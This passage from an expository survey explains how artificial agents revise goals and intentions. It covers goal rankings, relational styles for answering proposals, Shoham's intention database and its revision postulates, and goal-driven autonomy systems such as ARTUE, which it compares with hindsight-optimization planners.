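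Shapiro and Brewka allow goals to have equal priority, and Khan and Lespérance object that this can make an agent's choices unstable. If two equally important goals conflict, an unrelated new request could change which one the agent selects. A strict ranking prevents this, but someone has to decide the order of every pair of goals, and no number of less important goals can outweigh a more important one. Khan defends this second consequence with the example of a spacecraft, which should not risk exploding to achieve any number of lesser goals. The principle is less appealing for hospital errands. If collecting the samples ranked highest, the robot would collect them even if it could do ten other useful jobs in the same time. A planner with optional goals could compare the total values instead.

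### Sixteen ways to respond to a proposal

In the models described so far, an agent that receives a request either adopts the requester's goal or doesn't. De Giacomo and Lespérance wanted artificial companions and game characters to respond in more of the ways that people do. They took sixteen "relational styles" from the Elementary Pragmatic Model, which psychiatrists developed for family therapy, and added them to Khan and Lespérance's logic.

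In their example, Barney and Fred are at home, deciding what to do. They could play cards, watch a movie, have tea in the garden or go out. Fred suggests cards or a movie, and Barney suggests a movie or tea. The two proposals divide the options into four regions, namely what both proposed (the movie), what only Fred proposed (cards), what only Barney proposed (tea) and what neither proposed (going out). A style either accepts or rejects each region, which gives 2⁴ = 16 styles, numbered F0 to F15. These are the options that Fred accepts after the conversation in each style:

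| What Fred accepts from the proposals | If he rejects what neither proposed | If he accepts what neither proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F0: nothing | F8: going out |
| What both proposed | F1: movie | F9: movie or going out |
| What only Fred proposed | F2: cards | F10: cards or going out |
| Everything Fred proposed | F3: cards or movie | F11: cards, movie or going out |
| What only Barney proposed | F4: tea | F12: tea or going out |
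| Everything Barney proposed | F5: movie or tea | F13: movie, tea or going out |
| What only one of them proposed | F6: cards or tea | F14: cards, tea or going out |
| Everything either proposed | F7: cards, movie or tea | F15: anything |

Fred uses F5 if he obeys orders and F3 if he refuses to change his mind. If he uses F10, which De Giacomo and Lespérance nickname "Mary-Mary quite contrary", he rejects whatever Barney proposes, including the movie Fred himself had suggested.

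In the logic, Fred carries out a style in two steps. He drops his own proposal, ψ₁, and then adopts a new goal at the same rank, which joins the accepted regions with "or". For F7 the new goal is ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂, where ψ₂ is Barney's proposal, and for F8 it is ¬ψ₁ ∧ ¬ψ₂. Fred can skip the first step for F1, F2 and F3, because the new goal keeps or narrows ψ₁. De Giacomo and Lespérance prove that Fred always ends up with the new goal on his list, and that he actively pursues it if it is consistent with his more important goals.

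One of these more important goals is to do some activity. Fred keeps this goal throughout, and F8 depends on it. He adopts the goal of avoiding cards, the movie and tea, but still wants to do something, and going out is the only activity left. If there were more activities, he would know only what he had ruled out and would have to think further. De Giacomo and Lespérance call Fred's choice "creative" and link the styles in the right-hand column to research on human creativity. Nobody had proposed going out, so Fred does gain a goal that neither of them had when the conversation began. But going out was a known option from the start, and he chose it by elimination.

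Shapiro and colleagues' cooperative agent uses two of the sixteen styles. If a request is compatible with its goals, the agent keeps only the futures that satisfy both, as in F1. If the request conflicts with its goals, the agent keeps them unchanged, as in F3. According to studies that De Giacomo and Lespérance cite, people also use these two styles most, though they use all the others to some extent. Nobody had yet measured how often people switch between styles, so an artificial companion that picked styles at random in the same proportions as people do might still seem unnatural from one conversation to the next.

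The styles can also change through interaction. In the Elementary Pragmatic Model, each of the sixteen functions can apply to a person's style as well as to their proposals. This gives a table of 16 × 16 = 256 possible changes, which therapists have used to decide how to act towards a patient.

### What remains to be explained about requests

For goals that begin as requests, these models cover two of the four questions in unusual detail. They specify what can remove a goal and what can bring it back, and how knowledge or belief determines which requests the agent can pursue together. The history also shows what prompted the goal, because it includes the request and the name of the person who made it.

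They explain much less about why the agent responds to requests. The robot does so because its designer gave it an axiom that turns requests into goals, along with a ranking of those goals. In De Giacomo and Lespérance's model, the style is another input, and they leave how an agent selects a style to future work. The content of the goal comes from the pharmacist, so explaining it fully would also require explaining the pharmacist's goals.

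The robot also doesn't learn the pharmacist's reason for the request. Suppose the patient who needed the medicine goes home. The robot can still take the parcel to Ward 6, and it will unless the pharmacist remembers to cancel the request. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, the robot's reason *Q* is that the pharmacist asked, which remains true whether or not anyone needs the parcel.

Another way to change an agent's goals is to give it reasons. In *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (2024), a mother wants to motivate her son Bob to tidy his room. She can tell him things that change his beliefs, and any two different ones are enough to reverse his preference about tidying. Bob's new preference would be easier to explain than the robot's goal, because it follows from what he now believes. But the robot will fetch a parcel for anyone who asks, whereas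 this kind of persuasion works only if Bob already cares about something to which the new beliefs are relevant.

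## Shoham's database of intentions: keeping beliefs and commitments consistent

A robot that accepts requests all day builds up a list of commitments, each of which depends on beliefs that may turn out to be false. In 2009, the computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed treating the maintenance of this list as a database problem. A planner decides what the agent will do and sends its decisions to a database, which also stores the agent's beliefs. Whenever a new fact or decision arrives, the database must make the beliefs and commitments consistent again. Shoham's proposal was largely informal. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (Van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) developed it into a logic, using methods from the theory of belief revision.

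### How beliefs should change

Suppose the hospital robot believes that the lift is working, and that the lift's indicator light is on whenever the lift is working. It then sees that the light is off. These three statements cannot all be true, so the robot has to give up at least one of them.

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a set of rules for such cases, known as the AGM postulates. The agent must accept the new information, and its beliefs must then be consistent unless the new information contradicts itself. If the new information is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent simply adds it. Two statements with the same meaning must have the same effect. The remaining postulates make the results of related revisions agree with one another.

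The robot must therefore believe that the light is off, and give up either its belief about the lift or its belief about what the light shows. The postulates do not determine which. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon showed in 1991 that a method of revision satisfies them exactly when it works from a ranking of possible situations. Situations that fit the agent's old beliefs ψ come first, and the others follow in order of closeness. After learning φ, the agent considers possible only the highest-ranked situations in which φ is true:

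Mod(ψ ∘ φ) = min(Mod(φ), ≤<sub>ψ</sub>)

Mod(φ) is the set of situations in which φ is true, and ψ ∘ φ stands for the revised beliefs. If the robot ranks "lift working, light faulty" above "lift broken", it concludes that the light is faulty. If it ranks them equally, it no longer has a belief about whether the lift works. An agent could even give the same rank to every situation that conflicts with its old beliefs. It would satisfy the postulates, but when it saw the light, it would lose everything else it had learned, including where Ward 6 is.

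### Actions with times attached

In Shoham's database, an intention is a pair (*a*, *t*), meaning "do action *a* at time *t*". Unlike an intention in Cohen and Levesque's theory, it does not include a goal.

Van Zee and colleagues show why timing matters with a story about Bobby, a household robot. The first version of Bobby switches to each new request and never finishes anything. The second puts off shopping for dinner until the last moment, has to wait at an open bridge, and reaches the shop just after it closes. The third can follow a timetable but cannot rearrange it, so an order to clean the house at noon makes it miss the shopping at 2 pm. Shoham later applied his ideas to people's schedules in Timeful, a calendar application that Google bought in 2015.

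An intended action usually has preconditions, and the database treats them as assumptions. The agent must not believe they are false, but it doesn't have to believe they are true. A researcher can intend to present a paper at next year's conference without believing that the conference will accept it. If the conference rejects the paper, the researcher has to drop the intention.

Checking each action separately is not enough. Bobby has the money to buy food and the money to buy cleaning equipment, but cannot afford both. An earlier version of the logic, which Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham published in 2010, required only a possible course of events in which every precondition holds. Bobby's intentions would pass this test, because the money for each purchase is there as long as Bobby buys nothing. Van Zee and colleagues therefore give a whole sequence of actions its own precondition.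 For an action *a* at time *t* and an action *b* one step later, the intentions are coherent if the agent's beliefs are consistent with this formula:

◇₀ pre(*a*, *b*)<sub>*t*</sub>

Here pre(*a*, *b*)<sub>*t*</sub> means that at time *t* the agent is in a position to do *a* and then *b*, and ◇₀ means that this is possible as seen from time 0. If there is a gap between the two actions, some available action must be able to fill it.

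### Strong and weak beliefs

The database distinguishes two kinds of belief, following earlier work by Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge. Strong beliefs are about what can or must happen however the agent acts, such as "it is possible to collect the blood samples at 10". Weak beliefs also include whatever follows if the agent carries out its intentions. With SB for the strong beliefs, *I* for the set of intentions and Cn for "everything that follows from":

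WB = Cn(SB ∪ {do(*a*)<sub>*t*</sub> : (*a*, *t*) ∈ *I*})

If the robot intends to collect the samples at 10, it weakly believes that it will have them afterwards, so it can plan to hand them in at 11.

A new strong belief can make the agent drop an intention, but adopting an intention never changes a strong belief. Otherwise the robot could conclude that a locked ward was open because it intended to go there, which is the wishful thinking that BOID was designed to prevent. Weak beliefs change whenever intentions do. If the robot drops its intention to collect the samples, it no longer believes that it will have them.

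The distinction also solves a puzzle that Drew McDermott described in 1982. A program called Dudley has to rescue Nell, who is tied to a railway track. Dudley makes a plan, adds it to its model of the world, and concludes that Nell is no longer in danger. The plan now seems unnecessary, so Dudley deletes it, finds that Nell is in danger again, and starts over. In Shoham's database, Nell's rescue would be only a weak belief. The planner works from strong beliefs, which stay the same when Dudley adopts the plan, so Dudley still has a reason to rescue her.

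Weak beliefs can include actions that the agent never chose. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, and the only way to afford both is to rob a bank at time 1. The intentions are coherent because the robbery is possible, and Bobby weakly believes that it will rob a bank. Van Zee and colleagues suggest adding a strong belief that Bobby will never rob a bank, or removing robbery from its available actions. Both remedies require the designer to anticipate the unwanted action.

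### Learning a fact and adding an intention

The database can take in a new fact φ and a new intention *i* together. It revises the strong beliefs first, then the intentions:

(ψ, *I*) ∗ (φ, *i*) = (ψ ∘ φ, *I*) ⊗ *i*

The first step follows the AGM postulates and does not depend on the intentions. Van Zee and colleagues add five postulates for the second step, ⊗. The resulting intentions must be coherent with the beliefs. They must include the new intention if it is coherent with the beliefs by itself, even if that means dropping every older one. If the old and new intentions are all coherent together, the database keeps them all. It cannot add any others. It also cannot drop more than necessary, so restoring any dropped intention must make the set incoherent.

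Suppose that at 9 am the hospital robot intends to collect blood samples from Ward 6 at 10 and hand them in at the laboratory at 11. It believes that it will be able to hand them in only if the ward is open at 10 and it collects them then. The table shows which sets of intentions are coherent after it learns either that the laboratory will be closed at 11 or that the ward will be locked at 10:

| Intentions kept | Laboratory closed at 11 | Ward locked at 10 |
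|---|---|---|
| Collect and hand in | Incoherent | Incoherent |
| Collect only | Coherent | Incoherent |
| Hand in only | Incoherent | Incoherent |
| Neither | Coherent | Coherent |

If the ward is locked, the robot has to drop both intentions, because it would have no samples to hand in. If the laboratory is closed, it drops only the intention to hand them in. It must still collect the samples, because that intention is coherent and the postulates don't allow dropping it unnecessarily. A human porter would probably ask what the samples were for. The database doesn't record that purpose, whereas Cohen and Levesque's *Q* would let the robot drop an action that had lost its purpose.

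A dropped intention does not come back by itself. If the robot finds out at 9:30 that the ward will be open after all, it corrects its beliefs, but its list of intentions stays empty until the planner sends the intentions again. Shapiro and Brewka's agent could readopt the goal because it kept a record of the original request.

Now suppose that both the ward and the laboratory are open, and the planner adds the intention to ring the alarm at 10. The robot can do only one thing at a time, so the database drops the intention to collect the samples and, with it, the intention to hand them in. The database gives priority to the newest intention, whereas Shapiro and colleagues' cooperative agent gave priority to the oldest request. A request to fetch a newspaper at 10 would also displace the samples. Van Zee and colleagues assume that the planner has already decided that the new intention is worth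 adopting, so the database does not weigh its importance.

The order in which information arrives can also matter. In one of their examples, someone intends to go to the dentist and then eat out. They learn that they can't eat after seeing the dentist, and also decide to go to the cinema instead of eating. If the database processes both changes together, it keeps the dental appointment and replaces the meal with the cinema. If it processes the fact first, it might drop the appointment and keep the meal. The cinema then replaces the meal, and the person misses an appointment they could have kept.

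### What the representation theorem establishes

Van Zee and colleagues prove a counterpart of Katsuno and Mendelzon's result. A method of revision satisfies all the postulates exactly when it is possible to describe it by a ranking of situations and a selection function γ, which chooses the intentions to keep:

Mod(ψ′) = min(Mod(φ), ≤<sub>ψ</sub>) and *I*′ = γ<sub>*I*</sub>(Mod(ψ′), *i*)

The logic is limited to a fixed time horizon because a single formula cannot generally express everything an agent believes about an endless future. Within that horizon, the theorem shows that two agents with the same beliefs and intentions can respond differently to the same news only if their rankings or selection functions differ. The theorem is more informative about beliefs than about intentions. The five conditions on the selection function match the five postulates for intentions one for one, so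 the half about intentions largely restates the postulates.

The postulates often allow several results. Suppose the hospital robot intends to polish a corridor at 10 and deliver an urgent drug at 11, then learns that its battery has enough charge for only one. The postulates let it keep either intention. Van Zee and colleagues describe one complete method, which ranks situations by number and, after any new intention, gives priority to the earliest intentions. This works well enough for Bobby, who learns that it cannot afford both purchases and keeps the one it planned first, but the hospital robot would polish the corridor instead of delivering the urgent drug.

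### Revising desires, values and costs

A method that took importance into account would deliver the drug. In *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010) assign a value to each set of desires and a cost to each set of actions. An intention is a "recipe" that pairs an action with the result it should achieve. The agent must choose a set of recipes that it believes it can carry out and whose results are consistent. Of the sets that qualify, it must choose one with the highest benefit, which is value minus cost, as in planning with optional goals.

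If several choices tie, the agent takes one that keeps as many of its old intentions as possible. If some still tie, it takes the smallest of them. Grant and colleagues argue that an agent is more predictable to others when it changes little.

Their main example is a man in Paris who wants to visit a colleague in London, to have a good meal and not to be hungry. He plans to take a taxi to the airport, which would get him there early enough to eat well before his flight. The colleague then calls and promises to take him to a fine restaurant:

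| Plan | Cost | Benefit before the call | Benefit after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, meal at the airport, flight | 590 | 510 | 510 |
| Bus, takeaway, flight | 540 | 495 | 560 |
| Bus, meal at home, flight | 540 | 495 | 560 |
| Bus, flight | 520 | 480 | 540 |

After the call, the man gives up the taxi, although he could still take it and his original plan would satisfy all his desires. In van Zee and colleagues' database, he would have kept his plan because nothing had made it incoherent. Even with exact numbers, the postulates do not determine what he should do about food, because the two best plans have the same benefit and the same number of intentions, and each keeps only the flight from the old plan. Grant and colleagues assume that he buys the takeaway.

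Their postulates also cover changes to desires, values and costs. If his boss tells him that a taxi now costs only 10, he goes back to the taxi but keeps the takeaway. When he adds a desire, he must also specify the value of every set of desires that includes it, but Dubois and colleagues' method revises desires using only a ranking of their strengths.

Van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Wooldridge had taken a more algorithmic approach in 2007. They wrote procedures for updating beliefs, desires and intentions, and a logic to describe the resulting mental states. Grant and colleagues' postulates state what any acceptable procedure must achieve, but not how to make each change. They do suggest an obvious procedure, which is to list every possible set of recipes and compare them, but 20 recipes already give over a million sets. Deciding whether an agent could improve on its current intentions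 is NP-complete.

The amount of computation matters because the agent may have to find the best set again after every change. Rao and Georgeff's air traffic system stored intentions to avoid this repeated search. Grant and colleagues place their model between ordinary commitment and decision theory's continual optimisation, though their agent changes its intentions for any gain in benefit, however small.

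### Actions with uncertain outcomes

Both models assume that an agent knows what its actions will achieve. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In its example, Theo has $5 and intends to go to a concert tomorrow. He has at least a 90% chance of getting a ticket for $5 if he goes to the ticket office, and at most a 1% chance of receiving a free one in the post if he stays at home. He then forms a second intention, to buy a $5 drink tomorrow.

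Under the older definition, Theo's intentions are coherent, because he might be lucky and get the free ticket. Motamed and colleagues require a better chance than that. Intentions are coherent with an agent's beliefs if those beliefs allow for a policy for choosing actions that satisfies

probability of achieving the intentions > θ

The designer chooses the threshold θ to suit the application. With θ = 0, the chance of a lucky ticket is enough for Theo to intend both the concert and the drink. With θ = 0.05, he cannot intend both, so he gives up the concert when he adopts the intention to buy a drink. Even without the drink, he has to give up the concert if he learns that the band has become famous and his chance at the ticket office has fallen to 1%.

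The threshold affects weak beliefs too. If Theo intends only to go to the concert, he should expect to have no money left afterwards. With θ = 0 he cannot draw this conclusion, because he might get in free. With θ = 0.05, he disregards policies that depend on such luck and expects to spend his $5.

The same threshold applies whatever is at stake. With θ = 0.05, a robot would have to abandon a rescue that had a 4% chance of success, even if it had nothing else to do. The postulates also require the agent to accept every new intention. If a new intention is below the threshold, the agent's intentions become a contradiction. Van Zee and colleagues' database would instead refuse it and keep the old intentions that were still coherent. Motamed and colleagues plan to develop a version that accepts only coherent new intentions.

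### Commitments that several agents share

In *Rational Revision of Group Intentions*, Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to groups, where one agent may belong to several groups with different plans. They call a set of intentions weakly coherent if the agents could act so that every group achieves its intention. It is strongly coherent if each group's part in those actions is also enough to achieve its intention, whatever everyone else does.

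Their example is Alice and Bob, who have to write a proof and an introduction before they can discuss their paper and finish it:

| Alice intends to | Bob intends to | Together they intend to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the proof | Write the introduction | Finish the paper | Strongly coherent |
| Write the proof | Write the introduction, then discuss | Finish the paper | Only weakly coherent |
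| Write the introduction | Write the introduction | Finish the paper | Incoherent |

In the second row, Bob's own intention depends on Alice, because the discussion can't happen until she has written the proof. In the third row, nobody writes the proof.

Revising shared intentions often leads to ties. Suppose two hospital robots each intend to go to the alarm point, and the hospital then tells them that exactly one should go. One robot has to drop its intention, but the instruction doesn't favour either. Van Zee and colleagues' selection function would have to pick one. Motamed and colleagues consider an arbitrary choice unprincipled, so their method returns both solutions. A designer can narrow the options by ranking groups, for example by revising a core team's intentions only when there is no alternative. Motamed and colleagues also construct a method that keeps the old intentions for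 as long as possible and gives up their most distant parts first.

### Where a new intention comes from

If the hospital robot learns that there is smoke near the linen store, it can still collect the samples and hand them in, so Van Zee and colleagues' postulates require it to keep both intentions and add no others. The robot can acquire the intention to ring the alarm only if the planner sends it that intention, and the theory doesn't explain why the planner would.

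Grant and colleagues' agent can form a new intention after learning a fact. When the man in Paris hears that bad weather has made flying impossible, he gives up his trip and decides, without being asked, to eat at home, which is worth 35 to him and costs 20. He already wanted not to be hungry and had a recipe for it, and the change of plan made that recipe worth using. A hospital robot that valued its patients' safety and had a recipe connecting the alarm to it could likewise decide to ring the alarm. The designer would have to supply the desire, its value and the recipe.

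Desires usually explain intentions in this model, but an order can create the desire that makes an intention rational. If the man's boss tells him to call a customer and arrange a meeting, he has no desire that the meeting would satisfy, so the intention would not be rational. Under one of the postulates, he therefore gains a desire for the meeting, worth 1,100, as much as all his other desires together. Grant and colleagues admit that this number is arguably arbitrary. An order can also change his beliefs. If his wife asks him to buy a present for their son when he thinks he already has one, he trusts her and gives up that belief.

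Van Zee and colleagues recognise that goals are central to the problem, but they left them out to keep their analysis of revision simple. With goals, a database could replace a failed intention instead of only deleting it. For example, if the database recorded that the samples were for a blood test, the robot could take them to another laboratory when the first one closed. But the database would have to do some of the planner's work to find that alternative.

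## Goal-driven autonomy: changing goals after unexpected events

Van Zee and colleagues' database keeps a robot's intentions consistent once the planner has sent them, but the planner still has to decide that smoke warrants an alarm. Goal-driven autonomy is a design for agents that make such decisions themselves when something they did not predict happens. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced it along with ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), an agent that commands ships in a simulator. This work belongs to goal reasoning, the study of agents that deliberate about their goals and change them while acting.

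### From a surprise to a new goal

In one of ARTUE's test scenarios, a ship is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg, a severe storm comes up and another vessel begins to sink. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, describe how each part of ARTUE works. Suppose the cargo ship has to sail two legs to reach its port. (The route and the importance levels in this example are invented.)

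ARTUE first predicts what it should observe. Its planner breaks a task, such as delivering the cargo, into smaller tasks until it reaches actions the ship can carry out. For each action, it also returns an expectation of what should be true afterwards. For example, after the first leg, the ship should be at the halfway point with the cargo on board.

Next, ARTUE compares the expected facts *X* with the observed facts *O*. Any fact that is in one set but not the other is part of the discrepancy:

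*d* = (*O* \ *X*) ∪ (*X* \ *O*)

The ship is where it should be, but there are signs of a storm, so *d* = {storm signs}. Shakey's execution monitor would have missed the storm signs because it checked only the facts that the rest of the plan depended on.

ARTUE then looks for an explanation. It uses a program that tracks which conclusions depend on which assumptions, and finds that a storm must be approaching. According to the editorial of the *Special issue on goal reasoning*, Christine Task and colleagues proved that an agent does not need to know the true explanation, but that narrowing down the possibilities can lead it to more reasonable actions. For example, a hospital robot does not need to know whether the linen store or the room next to it is on fire, but it should rule out steam from the laundry.

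The fourth step is to form a goal. Experts have given ARTUE rules, called principles, each of which describes a situation, the goal it calls for and how important that goal is. Under one principle, an approaching storm might call for the goal "ship in shelter", with an importance of 3.

Finally, ARTUE decides which goal to pursue. Delivering the cargo has an importance of only 1, so ARTUE postpones it and sends the shelter goal to the planner. From its shelter, the ship sees the other vessel sinking, and another principle adds the goal of rescuing the crew, with an importance of 2. The ship waits for the storm to pass, rescues the crew and then delivers the cargo. If the experts had given the rescue an importance of 4, the ship would have left its shelter during the storm. ARTUE's importance levels are fixed, so it does not consider the rescue's chances of success.

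Carbonell had recognized that an agent open to interruptions must decide what deserves its attention. Goal-driven autonomy directs attention to whatever the agent failed to predict, so it depends on the quality of the agent's predictions. If they are too exact, the agent will stop to explain every small deviation. If a hospital robot has learned to expect smoke from a faulty heater every night, it will not treat the smoke as a discrepancy when the heater sets fire to the linen.

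### Testing ARTUE against agents that kept their goals

Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator that the US Navy uses to train officers in anti-submarine warfare. Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues (2009), in *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox*, had adapted it for research on intelligent agents. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, summarize the three scenarios:

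| Scenario | Goal at the start | What happens | Goals that the events add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Identify nearby ships | A submarine attacks | Identify and destroy the submarine |
| Iceberg | Transport cargo | A storm comes up and a ship sinks | Take shelter; rescue the crew |
| SubHunt | Find and destroy a submarine | The submarine lays mines | Clear the mines |

The experiment compared ARTUE with two simpler agents. PLAN1 made one plan at the start, and REPLAN made new plans but kept its original goal. Molineaux and colleagues concluded that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components was necessary and improved the results.

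The comparison shows that an agent benefits from being able to change its goals in these scenarios, but the comparison favours ARTUE. In Scouting, the agent earned a reward for destroying the submarine. REPLAN's only goal was to identify ships, so it had no reason to attack a submarine, however well it planned. ARTUE had a principle that gave it that goal. The result therefore depends partly on what the experts wrote into ARTUE, and doesn't show how a planner would have done if it had information about the reward for destroying submarines.

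### An underwater vehicle meets an unexpected vessel

Operators can lose contact with an underwater vehicle for weeks, so it may have to change its goals without asking anyone. Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) ran a version of ARTUE on a small underwater vehicle and called the work preliminary. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes the trial, which took place at a US Naval Research Laboratory site on Chesapeake Bay.

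The vehicle had three goals: to reach a starting point, survey an area as if searching for mines, and return to its launch point. During the survey, it detected engine noise that it had not predicted. It inferred that another vessel was nearby, but no rule gave it a new goal in response, so it continued the survey. In some runs it also detected sonar pings and inferred that a hostile vessel was searching for it. A rule then gave it the high-priority goal of reaching a safe point. It circled there until the pings stopped, inferred that the hostile vessel had left, and resumed the survey.

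The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated runs and then in all six runs in the water, three with a hostile vessel and three with a neutral one. The six successes in the water are weak evidence of reliability, because a vehicle that responded correctly only 80% of the time would still succeed in all six runs about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

The trial was also easier than it sounds. The other vessel was simulated, and the agent received its sounds already labelled as "engine noise" or "active pings", so it never had to recognize a ship from real sonar. The water was calm. The team had also written the rule to retreat in response to pings. A much simpler controller, with one rule for pings and another for silence, would have followed much the same course.

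The trial did show that a small moving vehicle's limited computer can run the whole cycle. It also tested a remedy for overly exact predictions, in which the planner predicted a range of acceptable values for quantities such as position. These ranges were wide enough to absorb the sensor noise during the trial. Four years later, *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies* (2022) reported that another team working on underwater vehicles had not yet used goal-driven autonomy in field trials.

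### Learning which goals to form

Writing principles by hand takes a lot of work, and ARTUE cannot respond properly to a situation its experts did not foresee. Powell and colleagues therefore built T-ARTUE, which starts without principles and learns them from an expert. It stores each lesson as a case recording the situation, the discrepancy, the explanation, and the goal the expert chose. When something unexpected happens, T-ARTUE finds the most similar case and adopts its goal. The less similar that case is, the more likely T-ARTUE is to query the expert instead.

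Learning which facts matter is difficult because each case contains 40 to 70 facts, and typically no more than five are relevant to the goal. T-ARTUE might seek shelter partly because a helicopter is in the same place as last time. To avoid such mistakes, it looks for facts that recur in at least three cases with the same goal and asks the expert to confirm the pattern. The expert can also review its choices after a run and point out, for example, that only the signs of a storm should have counted.

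Powell and colleagues compared T-ARTUE with ARTUE, which used hand-written principles. T-ARTUE reached 90% of ARTUE's performance after 5 training runs and an average of 26.9 questions in the submarine scenario, and after 15 runs and an average of 11.2 questions in the iceberg scenario. Without criticism after each run, it sometimes failed catastrophically because it could not correct an early mistake. The "expert" was a program that always had the right answer, so the experiment did not test how T-ARTUE would cope with a person's mistakes or disagreements between experts.

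Another successor, M-ARTUE, replaces rules about particular situations with three general needs: to serve its operators (social), to visit new states (exploration), and to gather and conserve resources while keeping its future options open (opportunity). Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, in *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, explain that it considers every possible goal and scores each one by how well it would meet these needs:

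score(*g*) = sum over the three needs of (urgency of the need × how well *g* meets it)

This resembles Luck and d'Inverno's method of choosing goals by their effect on motivations. In a preliminary study, M-ARTUE did about as well as an agent with rules written for the task. M-ARTUE's designers still chose the three needs, but they did not have to foresee each situation.

An agent can also learn to predict goals before it receives them. In *Learning-driven Goal Generation*, Alberto Pozanco, Susana Fernández and Daniel Borrajo developed a method for learning models that predict when goals will appear, so that the planner can consider future goals as well as current ones. They tested it in a grid world inspired by unmanned aircraft, according to the *Special issue on goal reasoning*. If the hospital laboratory asked for blood samples at about ten most mornings, a robot that had learned this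 could arrange its earlier deliveries to finish near the right ward. The robot would still need another way to judge whether the request was worth fulfilling.

### The goal life cycle

ARTUE ends each cycle by choosing among pending goals, but an agent that meets a difficulty often has better options than switching to another goal. Roberts and colleagues describe these options by following a goal through a life cycle. The agent formulates a goal, selects it, and expands it by finding possible plans. It then commits to one plan, dispatches it for execution, and marks the goal as finished if execution succeeds. The agent can drop the goal at any point before it is finished.

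If something notable happens while the agent is carrying out the plan, it evaluates the effect on its goal and chooses a response. In the main example, a current pushes a vehicle off its course to a waypoint:

| Response | What the agent changes | What the vehicle might do |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing | Carry on, because the drift does not affect the goal |
| Adjust | Its model of the world | Expect to drift further from its preferred course |
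| Repair | Part of the plan | Allow more time |
| Re-expand | The whole plan | Plan again from scratch because of an obstacle |
| Defer | When it pursues the goal | Keep the goal for when conditions improve |
| Formulate | The goal | Abandon the waypoint and adopt a new goal |

Ordinary replanning is a special case that uses only some of these responses. Goal-driven autonomy is another special case, which adds explanation and new goals. The hospital robot could re-expand the delivery if the lift broke down, or defer it if the ward were closed until noon.

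The stages resemble those of Castelfranchi and Paglieri. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues' robot also moves goals back to earlier stages. But in those models, certain beliefs determine how far a goal can advance. Roberts and colleagues don't specify a method, so an agent might select goals by a simple rule or a learned policy.

They also give each goal an inertia value, which measures how strongly the agent resists changing the goal's status. Inertia depends on factors such as how far the goal has advanced, how many resources the agent has committed to it, and how long it has stayed at its current stage. Here the designer simply adds inertia, which Paglieri and Castelfranchi had trouble deriving from beliefs and goals.

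To choose among the responses, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time, counting later rewards less:

reward₀ + γ × reward₁ + γ² × reward₂ + …, with 0 ≤ γ < 1

The agent solves a Markov decision process whose states describe its goals and whose actions are ways of managing them. Someone has to supply the rewards, or a signal from which the agent can learn them. Treating goal management as a decision process also raises the question of why it should need a different kind of program from planning.

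### Could a planner do the same job?

In experiments that Klenk, Molineaux and Aha published in 2013, an agent with a goal reasoner did better than one that planned once and one that kept replanning for its original goal. Paredes and Ruml, in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, argue that these were the wrong planners to compare it with. The scenarios depended on things the agent could not see, such as hidden enemies, and they suggest that a planner that took such possibilities into account might do just as well.

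Their own planner uses a method called hindsight optimization. It imagines several complete worlds that fit what it knows, finds a good plan in each, and averages the costs. For an action *a* that leads from state *s* to state *s*′, with *N* imagined worlds *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the estimated cost is:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = cost of *a* + (1/*N*) × sum of plancost(*s*′, *w*ᵢ)

The agent takes the action with the lowest estimate, observes the result and starts again. Suppose a navy ship can stay where it is or move next to a cargo ship for a penalty of 1. In three of ten imagined worlds, a hidden submarine will damage the cargo ship, for a penalty of 20, unless the navy ship moves now. The average penalty is 6 for staying and 1 for moving, so the navy ship moves, although it has detected nothing and nobody gave it the goal of guarding the cargo ship.

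Paredes and Ruml recreated three of the 2013 scenarios in a small grid world, where a harvester earns 50 for bringing food to its base and loses 1 for each move and 10 for meeting an enemy. In the first test, the harvester was heading for food at position 7 when it found some at position 4 and took that back to base instead. In the second, it took a defender along before it had seen any enemy. In the third, it discovered that obstacles blocked the way to one piece of food and went for another. The planner's objective throughout was to collect as much reward as possible, though an observer could describe each of these as a change of goal.

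Paredes and Ruml's tests were demonstrations on one map, ten maps and one map respectively, with no goal reasoner for comparison. McKenney and Ruml tested the same method more thoroughly, in 200 random worlds where a navy ship protects four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines. Its average costs were lower than those of navy ships that stayed still, moved at random, patrolled a fixed route, or changed their patrol after an attack. Only a version that could see every submarine did better. The planner also produced patrols without being instructed to.

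McKenney and Ruml conclude that hindsight optimization works as well as goal-driven autonomy, but they did not test a goal-driven agent either. Their patrol strategies only resemble PLAN1 and REPLAN, the agents that ARTUE had already beaten. Their criticism of the original evidence is stronger. ARTUE performed worse without its goal reasoning, but that does not show that every agent needs goal reasoning. An engine also performs worse if its carburettor is removed, yet an engine designed with fuel injection doesn't need one and might be better.

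The planner's knowledge also came from its designers. They set the penalty for losing a cargo ship at 80 and for losing the navy ship at 40, and gave the planner a model of how submarines behave. These penalties let the planner compare a small chance of a large loss with a small loss that is certain, which ARTUE's fixed importance levels do not allow. But if the designers had left out the penalty for losing a cargo ship, the planner would not have made the navy ship protect one, however much it planned.

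### The case for keeping goals separate

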